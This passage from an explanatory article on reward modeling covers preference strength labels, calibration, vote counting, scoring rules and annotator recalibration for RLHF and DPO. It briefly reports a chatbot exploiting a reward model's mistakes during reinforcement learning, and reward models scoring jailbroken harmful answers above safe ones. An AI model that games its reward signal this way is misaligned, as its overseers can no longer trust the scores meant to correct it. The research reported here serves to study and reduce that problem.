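| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Examples with high agreement worked better for checking facts, while examples with a range of agreement levels worked better for judging a summary's relevance and coherence. One explanation is that a dataset of clear cases contains few of the small differences a reward model needs to learn subtler judgments. But the sets were small, and the random sample, which had a similar mix of agreement levels to the range set, did nearly as well as that set on some measures.

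*ResponseRank* later supported the idea that agreement is informative. It also included a control that replaced the strengths with random ones. Even this version beat the paper's main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to strength labels may therefore come from a loss function that happens to reduce overfitting. A developer can test whether the labels themselves help by shuffling them and training again.

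### When accurate probabilities lead to worse answers

The geometric averaging paper found that a method can predict preferences well and still produce a worse chatbot. It compared ordinary DPO, a version of DPO that uses soft labels as target probabilities, and its own method. The language model PaLM 2-L produced the soft labels, wrote the reference answers, and judged how often each chatbot's answers beat them.

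| Task | Ordinary DPO | Soft labels as target probabilities | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans for everyday activities | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

On the planning task, the chatbot trained on target probabilities wrote the worst plans of the three, even though it was the best at predicting which of two plans the AI judge would prefer, averaged over three kinds of test pairs. The researchers' explanation is that they set the chatbot to choose the most likely next word every time, so a response that people prefer is of little use if it remains less likely than a worse one.

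The formula for the policy's odds shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model gives B four times as often as A, and 60% of people prefer A. At β = 0.5, the correct target of 0.60 multiplies the odds of A by 2.25. B is still ahead at 64%, so a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer will give B every time. With the exaggerated target of 0.75, the factor is 9 and A comes out ahead. The developer could also put A ahead without exaggerating the target, by keeping it at 0.60 and lowering β to 0.25, which raises the factor to 5.1.

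Geometric averaging avoids the problem by multiplying the reward gap inside the loss by $2z - 1$. A label of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 0.9, a label of 0.75 gives 0.5, and a label of 0.5 removes the pair's influence. For any label above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the label affects how strongly training widens the gap but no longer sets the gap at which it should stop. The method defines soft labels as probabilities but uses them more like weights.

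### A calibrated reward model from uncalibrated ratings

A reward model can be calibrated even if the annotators' ratings are not, because it can be trained only on which response they preferred, ignoring how strongly. Anthropic trained its 2022 reward models this way and tested them on held-out comparisons. For pairs with a given reward gap, it measured how often the model ranked the crowdworker's choice higher, and compared this with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives for that gap. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

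Calibration matters because Anthropic used the scores as the reward. If a gap of 1 between two responses' scores means that 73% of crowdworkers prefer the higher-scoring one, a developer can predict how people will receive the trained chatbot. But Anthropic found that calibration worsened at high scores, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. When Anthropic trained separate reward models on two halves of the data and used one of them to train a chatbot, the two models' scores agreed early on. Later, the second model gave lower scores than the first, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting the first model's mistakes.

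Later studies usually report the expected calibration error. They group predictions by probability, compare each group's average prediction with the observed frequency, and average the differences. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on people's interactions with chatbots, then fitted two numbers that convert its score differences into probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* checked predictions of whether a response was bad, normal or good.

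| Study | What the predictions were compared with | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ* | Correct choices on RewardBench | Below 10 points |
| *WildReward*, after fitting two numbers | Correct choices on RM-Bench | Below 3 points |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, with added quality labels | Quality levels on RewardBench | 5.2 points |

The errors concern different events, so the table doesn't show which model is best calibrated. A 10-point error can matter a great deal, since predicting 0.70 instead of 0.60 raises the factor on the policy's odds from 2.25 to 5.4 at β = 0.5. These benchmarks have an answer key, whereas measuring a population share requires many people's votes on the same pair. A reward model that gave one goldfish poem a 95% chance of being preferred would be badly wrong about readers in general, but a test without such poems wouldn't detect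 the error.

An overall calibration check can also hide errors within topics. Suppose a reward model predicts that people will prefer the favoured response 75% of the time on equal numbers of coding and medical pairs, but the true share is 85% for coding and 65% for medicine. The average is 75%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. At β = 0.5, training on its rewards multiplies the policy's odds of giving the favoured response over the other by 9 on both topics, when the correct factor is 32 for coding and 3.4 for medicine.

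Calibrated ratings don't guarantee a calibrated reward model. Even if annotators say 75% exactly when 75% of people agree, a model that memorizes individual votes will make overconfident predictions. In the *Secrets of RLHF* experiments, the ordinary loss on the tenth of training pairs with the strongest preferences quickly fell to almost zero, which requires the model to predict the preferred response with nearly 100% confidence in each pair. Softening the labels prevented this and improved accuracy on new pairs. A reward model calibrated on one chatbot's responses may also stop being calibrated once training changes how the chatbot writes.

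### What accuracy benchmarks miss

A practitioner might reply that the choice of reading hardly affects benchmark scores, and there is good evidence for this. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the same 27-billion-parameter model with eight different loss functions and measured its average score on RewardBench.

| Loss function | How it treats the reward gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
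| Bradley–Terry | As log odds | 93.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | As log odds, after dividing by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | As log odds, with more weight on difficult pairs | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | As above, and discourages near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | Only requires it to exceed a fixed margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | As log odds, with a differently curved loss | 92.9 |
| Margin with squared error | Should equal the same fixed margin for every pair | 92.3 |
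| Cross-entropy on single responses | Judges each response separately as good or bad | 87.6 |

Seven of the eight scores are within 1.5 points of each other. When Liu and colleagues later removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the Bradley–Terry model's score rose by 0.5, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. The plain Bradley–Terry loss did best. However, Afsharrad and colleagues have since found an advantage for ordered logit on data with real strength ratings.

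But this result also shows that accuracy reveals little about the size of gaps. A temperature of 2, for instance, would double the best-fitting gaps. A developer who used a gap of 2 instead of 1 in reinforcement learning at β = 0.5 would multiply the policy's odds by 55 instead of 7.4, with almost no change in the benchmark score. The squared-error loss even pushes the gaps for a misspelling and a dangerous medical error toward the same size, and it lowers the score by 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the even higher scores of their later, unreleased models reflect better rewards for training or overfitting to the benchmark.

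Razin and colleagues add that benchmarks often use responses unlike those the chatbot will produce during training. They also proved that the best reward model for one chatbot may be a poor choice for another, which no single leaderboard score can reflect. This is because a reward model may separate the first chatbot's responses well but barely separate the second's.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested models from RewardBench 2 on how well they predicted which of four responses was best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, so calibration adds some information beyond accuracy. The relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, where a small slip can make a whole answer wrong. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration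 on the trained chatbot to future research.

*ResponseRank* proposes measuring gap sizes directly, by correlating the absolute sizes of the predicted and true gaps. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change the correlation, which is reasonable because a developer can correct for that scaling with β. The exact calculation requires the true gaps, which are known in a simulation but not in real preference data.

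The best evidence for practitioners comes from NVIDIA, which trained chatbots with the plain, margin and scaled losses in DPO and found them indistinguishable on Arena Hard. This suggests that how the ratings are read makes little difference on average, at least for one dataset and one benchmark. But an average over all prompts could hide that a chatbot had changed too much in one language and too little in another.

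## How calibrated preference probabilities could be obtained

A developer who wants correct reward gaps in every language and topic has to find out how often people agree. The most direct way is to show the same two responses to many people and count their votes.

### Counting votes

A vote count measures the population share without assuming anything about what rating words mean. If a share $p$ of people prefer A and $n$ randomly chosen people vote, the standard error of the observed share is

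$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives the results for a true share of 0.75.

| Annotators per pair | Standard error | Chance of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.04 | Practically zero |

If 75% of people prefer one response and 25% prefer the other, three annotators would still be unanimous 44% of the time. A margin of error of 5 points takes about 300 votes per pair, or 3 million for a dataset of 10,000 pairs. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) decided against collecting several human judgments for each pair in existing datasets because of the cost.

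Training doesn't need such precise shares, because a reward model pools similar pairs. One vote on each of 100,000 pairs costs the same as ten votes on each of 10,000, and it covers ten times as many pairs. Repeated votes are more valuable for testing a model, and two per pair are enough. Suppose the model predicts a probability $q$ that people prefer A, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two independent votes, each 1 for A and 0 for B. Then

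$$\mathbb{E}[(q-y_1)(q-y_2)] = (q-p)^2$$

For example, if the model predicts that 70% of people prefer A and the true share is 90%, two people both choose A 81% of the time, which gives a product of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They split 18% of the time (0.3 × −0.7 = −0.21) and both choose B 1% of the time (−0.7 × −0.7 = 0.49). The average product is 0.04, the square of the 20-point error. A few thousand pairs with two votes each would therefore be enough to estimate the typical size of a model's errors, and a company could repeat the test for each language.

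### Recalibrating each annotator

A company can also learn what a particular person's ratings mean. Suppose every annotator rates the same 200 pairs, and the company calculates the agreement rate for each person's labels separately. The table shows invented results for two annotators.

| Label | Annotator 1: ratings | Annotator 1: colleague agrees | Annotator 2: ratings | Annotator 2: colleague agrees |
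|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 81 (81%) |
| Better | 60 | 43 (72%) | 70 | 63 (90%) |
| Much better | 40 | 34 (85%) | 30 | 29 (97%) |

Applying Apple's 75% target to both people's "slightly better" ratings would imply a reward gap of 1.10 for each, but their observed rates imply gaps of 0.32 and 1.45. OpenAI corrected for this kind of difference more coarsely, by using a separate confidence cut-off for each labeler.

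The rates for the rarer labels are noisy, so the company would do better to fit a curve for each person, such as

$$P(\text{colleague agrees}) = \sigma(a + b s)$$

where $s$ is 1, 2 or 3 for the three labels. The curve needs only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and ratings at every level help to estimate them.

A new annotator might have given only five "slightly better" ratings, all matching a colleague's choice. Taken literally, those ratings imply 100% agreement and an infinite reward gap. The usual remedy is pooling, which pulls such estimates toward the group's average. If the group's rate is 70%, the company can add 20 imaginary ratings, 14 of them matching. The new annotator's rate becomes (5 + 14)/(5 + 20), or 76%, while the first annotator's moves only from 58% to 60%. Twenty imaginary ratings suit a group whose true rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If annotators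 differ less than that, the company should add more.

The method suits a small, stable workforce. Having 1,000 annotators each rate 200 shared pairs would require 200,000 ratings, and HelpSteer2's annotators rated only about 75 pairs each on average.

Even correctly recalibrated percentages can bias training targets, because using them in place of votes pulls the average toward 50%. If 90% of people prefer A, and everyone rates their choice "slightly better", which recalibrates to 81%, the average target for A is only 75%. A developer with plenty of data should train on the votes and use the recalibrated percentages to forecast agreement on pairs with only one rating, or to choose which pairs need more votes.

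Other models correct for differences between annotators during training. A 2026 statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's textbook of the same title), describes a common model that gives each annotator a "rationality parameter". This parameter usually multiplies the reward gap between two responses, so an annotator with a value of zero chooses at random and one with a high value nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. The model uses only choices, so a company would still need something like the curve above to interpret strength ratings.

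The company also has to decide whose answers to compare an annotator's with. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checking annotators against experts works poorly for preferences, because annotators legitimately differ. They propose checking whether each annotator is self-consistent instead. This is fairer to someone with unusual taste, but a reader who always prefers the less popular goldfish poem is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't show how many others agree.

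### Asking for the percentage

Annotators can also estimate what share of people would prefer a response. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people "If you asked 10 people, how many would prefer answer A" for 150 pairs of responses. They averaged the three answers to estimate what users would prefer. They believe this is more reliable than asking for each annotator's own preference, but they didn't compare the answers with a large vote on the same pairs.

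Collins, Bhatt and Weller could make such a comparison in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) because an earlier project had collected about 51 votes for each of the images they used. They showed 248 people small, often ambiguous photographs and asked for the most probable of ten categories, its probability and, optionally, a second choice. They also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. About six people saw each image.

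| Training labels | Calibration error on held-out images |
|---|---|
| One category per image | 0.277 |
| Shares from about 51 votes | 0.201 |
| Average of about six people's probabilities | 0.203 |

Six stated distributions were about as useful as 51 votes. Each answer took considerably longer, so the method reduces cost less than it reduces the number of people needed. The result may not apply to matters of taste. Someone who can't tell whether a blurry shape is a car or a truck can guess that others will struggle too, but someone who loves a poem may not realize that nearly half of readers dislike it.

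### Paying for honest answers

A company could give annotators a reason to think carefully about the percentage by paying according to a scoring rule. Suppose an annotator states a probability $q$ that a second person will choose A. The company then pays a bonus of $1-(q-y)^2$ dollars, where $y$ is 1 if the second person does choose A and 0 otherwise. If the annotator believes the probability is $p$, the expected bonus is

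$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The annotator controls only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the bonus otherwise. The table shows the expected bonus for someone who believes the probability is 80%. The last column shows the expected bonus if the company subtracts the distance between $q$ and $y$ instead of its square.

| Stated probability | Expected bonus, squared distance | Expected bonus, plain distance |
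|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| 70% | $0.83 | $0.62 |
| 80% | $0.84 | $0.68 |
| 90% | $0.83 | $0.74 |
| 100% | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Honesty pays best under the first rule, while the second rewards people for claiming to be certain.

The bet needs an event that settles it. If the company wants the population share, the event can be the choice of a person drawn at random from the relevant population. That person should get a flat fee for stating a preference and should not bet, since a second bettor might choose whatever seems popular. If the company wants to know how stable a preference is, the annotator's own choice a month later can settle the bet. For the chemistry question, an expert's answer can settle it. No event can settle whether one goldfish poem "is better", so a company can't use a scoring rule to check confidence in that statement.

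People who dislike risk have a reason to shade their answers toward 50%, because this makes the bonus less variable. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui removed this reason by replacing the variable bonus with a chance to win a fixed prize. An honest report then gives the best chance of winning, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

In practice, people still distort their answers. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the exact probability that a computer had selected a red urn and asked them to report it, with $8 at stake. They told all participants that an honest report would maximize their chance of winning.

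| What else participants received | Reports that differed from the stated probability |
|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| No figures | 21.7% |

Explaining the incentives in detail nearly doubled the number of false reports. When the true probability was not 50%, more than half of the false reports lay between the true probability and 50%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* re-analysed the data and confirmed this shift toward 50%. Danz and colleagues point out that misreporting in this way costs participants very little. Someone who believes 80% but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning from 84% to 83%, a loss worth 8 cents. If annotators reported 70% when they believed 80%, the best-fitting reward gap would fall from 1.39 to 0.85. A company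 that uses a scoring rule should therefore tell annotators that honesty pays best and provide the formula only on request. Of the 60 participants who saw no figures, one asked for the details.

There is less evidence from paid online work, and most of it concerns bonuses for correct answers rather than for honest percentages. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for workers who analysed content, and found that performance varied considerably with task difficulty. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested "peer truth serum", a bonus that depends on other workers' answers. The bonus corrected biases that workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

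*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 90 workers compared responses and received a bonus if they answered every "golden" question correctly. For these questions, the researchers chose real comparisons in which a reward model gave one response a probability above 99.99% of being preferred. These separated careful from careless workers better than golden questions that told workers which answer to give. But a worker can pass such a test without being able to tell a 60% preference from an 80% one.

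### Training a model to predict the split

Once a company has votes, it can train a language model to predict them for new pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained such a judge, or autorater, to state the probability that people prefer response B. They trained one version by imitation on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and another by reinforcement on 50,000 prompts with one label each, using a scoring rule as the reward. As with a person, the model earns the highest average reward by stating the true share of people who prefer B, even if each pair has only one vote.

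Li and colleagues generated the labels by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare responses while playing randomly chosen personas. They treated the split among its answers as the population's preference. The table shows how well several methods predicted that split on 1,000 new prompts with ten labels each. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Temperature scaling leaves the judge unchanged and divides its internal scores by one number, fitted on separate data.

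| Method | Gemma: typical error | Gemma: calibration error | Qwen: typical error | Qwen: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability, no training | 35 points | 11.8 points | 43 points | 18.5 points |
| Temperature scaling | 29 | 8.3 | 34 | 15.3 |
| Imitation, ten labels per prompt | 31 | 9.7 | 34 | 13.4 |
| Reinforcement, squared-distance rule | 28 | 8.8 | 30 | 10.2 |
| Reinforcement, logarithmic rule | 31 | 11.4 | 35 | 14.7 |

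Reinforcement with the squared-distance rule gave the smallest typical errors, but temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error on Gemma. A developer should try temperature scaling first, since it takes one number and no retraining.

Typical errors of 28 to 30 points are large for a judge meant to supply probabilities. Part of the error arises because ten labels measure the split imprecisely, but on Gemma at least 23 points would remain without that imprecision. The calibration errors are much smaller because overestimates and underestimates cancel within each group of pairs.

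The calibration errors may measure predictions against the majority verdict rather than the split among the ten labels. Li and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared distance between predictions and outcomes. If the outcomes were those same ten labels, the Brier score would exceed the squared error by the same amount for every method. On Gemma the excess varies from 0.018 to 0.039, so the outcome was probably the majority verdict. If the calibration errors also use the majority verdict, a judge that correctly predicted an 80% preference would look underconfident.

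Li and colleagues conclude that a budget is better spent on many prompts with one label each than on fewer prompts with ten labels each. This agrees with the arithmetic of votes, but their experiment changed the training method along with the data. With the logarithmic rule, training by reinforcement had a higher calibration error than training by imitation on both models.

Their training did reduce one clear fault, sensitivity to the order of the responses. When the researchers swapped the order, Qwen kept the same verdict only 50% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. The judges also did well on a set of 1,000 comparisons, each rated by three human experts. The Gemma judge agreed with the expert majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This tests whether the judge can pick the majority's choice. Testing its percentages would require applying the two-vote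 calculation above to human votes.

### Margins from predicted disagreement

Padmakumar and colleagues also used a model's votes in place of people's, but turned them into margins. They asked Llama 3 70B to compare each training pair ten times and set the margin to

$$m = \frac{|k - 5|}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of votes for A. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a tie gives 0. The reward model still learned from the original human choice, with this margin subtracted from the reward gap.

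They then compared its predictions with the population shares that their three annotators had estimated.

| Test pairs | Average error, existing reward model | Average error, with margins |
|---|---|---|
| From datasets used in training (100) | 21.8 points | 19.8 points |
| From other datasets (50) | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| Prompts with several good answers (106) | 26.3 | 23.4 |
| Prompts with one correct answer (44) | 16.3 | 15.8 |

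In one example, the prompt is a question about the best season of the year, and the two answers are "Fall" and "Autumn". The existing model gave "Fall" a 68% chance of being preferred, and the model with margins gave it 52%.

The improvements are modest and may not all come from the margins. Padmakumar and colleagues trained the new model themselves and tuned its learning rate, but the existing model was a public one they downloaded. Training a second model in the same way without margins would have been a fairer comparison.

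Even if Llama predicted disagreement perfectly, these margins would inflate the implied probabilities, as Meta's did. A true share of 75% would come out as 80%. The margins strengthen the training pressure to increase the reward gap only on pairs where people agree. A contested pair gets no margin, so its single label increases the reward gap as strongly as it would under the plain loss.

### Keeping only the order

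*ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by preference strength within a group, such as one annotator's choices, without assigning a number to each signal of strength. Suppose an annotator chooses between two poems in 1.2 seconds and between two recipes in 2.3 seconds. Faster choices often indicate stronger preferences, so the method trains the reward model to produce a larger reward gap between the poems than between the recipes, without specifying how large.

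The loss treats the comparisons as competitors in a race and adds an imaginary competitor with a score of zero. For two comparisons with reward gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that they finish in that order, both ahead of zero, is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

If the gap is 2 for the poems and 1 for the recipes, the probability is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 0.22 and the loss rises, even though the model still prefers the right poem and the right recipe. A gap above zero means that the model ranks the chosen response higher. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can mix in data that have no strength signal.

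In the simulations with annotators of different speeds, a rival method that used a fixed formula to convert response times into reward gaps did worse than ignoring the times. Developers who convert every annotator's "slightly better" into the same percentage risk a similar problem.

Real response times were much less useful. Ranking by them performed poorly on MultiPref, possibly because annotators also spent time rating the strength of each preference and justifying their choices. When the method used agreement among the four annotators instead, it matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. The researchers also trained simulated robots and a driving program. These generally behaved better with better reward models, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

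A reward gap from this method is no longer the log odds of a choice, because the ranking within each group also affects it. A developer who needs probabilities can restore them by fitting a single scaling factor to held-out votes, as in temperature scaling.

### What a correct share can hide

Even if one of these methods tells a developer exactly what share of people prefer each response, training on those preferences can still go wrong. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. If 80% of users prefer an answer without it, the chatbot learns to leave out information that the other 20% may need to afford college, even though the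 80% figure is correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response has the higher average benefit.

A reward model can rank a response above one that most people prefer, even when its training data gives the correct share of votes for every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks each response by its average share of votes against all the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B averages 70% of the votes and A averages 60%, so the model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

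| Response | Share of votes against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that only 42% do.

Their proposed method gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so that a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With one version of the method, the text of a response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two without labeling which was which.

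The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of tests. Another version of the new method, which ranked responses by the low end of their ranges, did this in 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method draws the scores of two responses independently, so it has the same problem with the goldfish poems as the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model.

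Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, describe a related problem in which a model predicts that half of viewers will feel content when they look at a Van Gogh painting and half will feel sad. The prediction is equally well calibrated whether there are two groups with opposite reactions or every viewer is torn. Finding out which group a viewer belongs to helps only in the first case.

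Their method trains a model to list the beliefs people might hold, estimate how common each one is and predict how its holders would answer. On opinion surveys and safety ratings of chatbot conversations, it reduced the error in predicting each group's answers by up to 44% compared with the best alternative. On reactions to paintings and photographs, the reduction was at most 12%. The lists aren't always right. For one landscape, the model estimated that 37% of viewers held a belief that leads mostly to sadness, but no annotator had chosen sadness. All the tests used fixed answer options, and none involved comparing two AI responses.

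For preference data, a company could tell the two cases apart more simply by asking the same people twice. If the population is split evenly between two opposed groups, two randomly chosen people agree half the time, but nearly everyone repeats their own choice. If everyone is torn, people also repeat their own choice only half the time. The original strength ratings may also help, since opposed readers would tend to call their favourite "much better" and torn readers would tend to call it "slightly better". This difference disappears if a developer converts those labels to 95% and 65% and averages them across readers, because the average is 50% in both cases.
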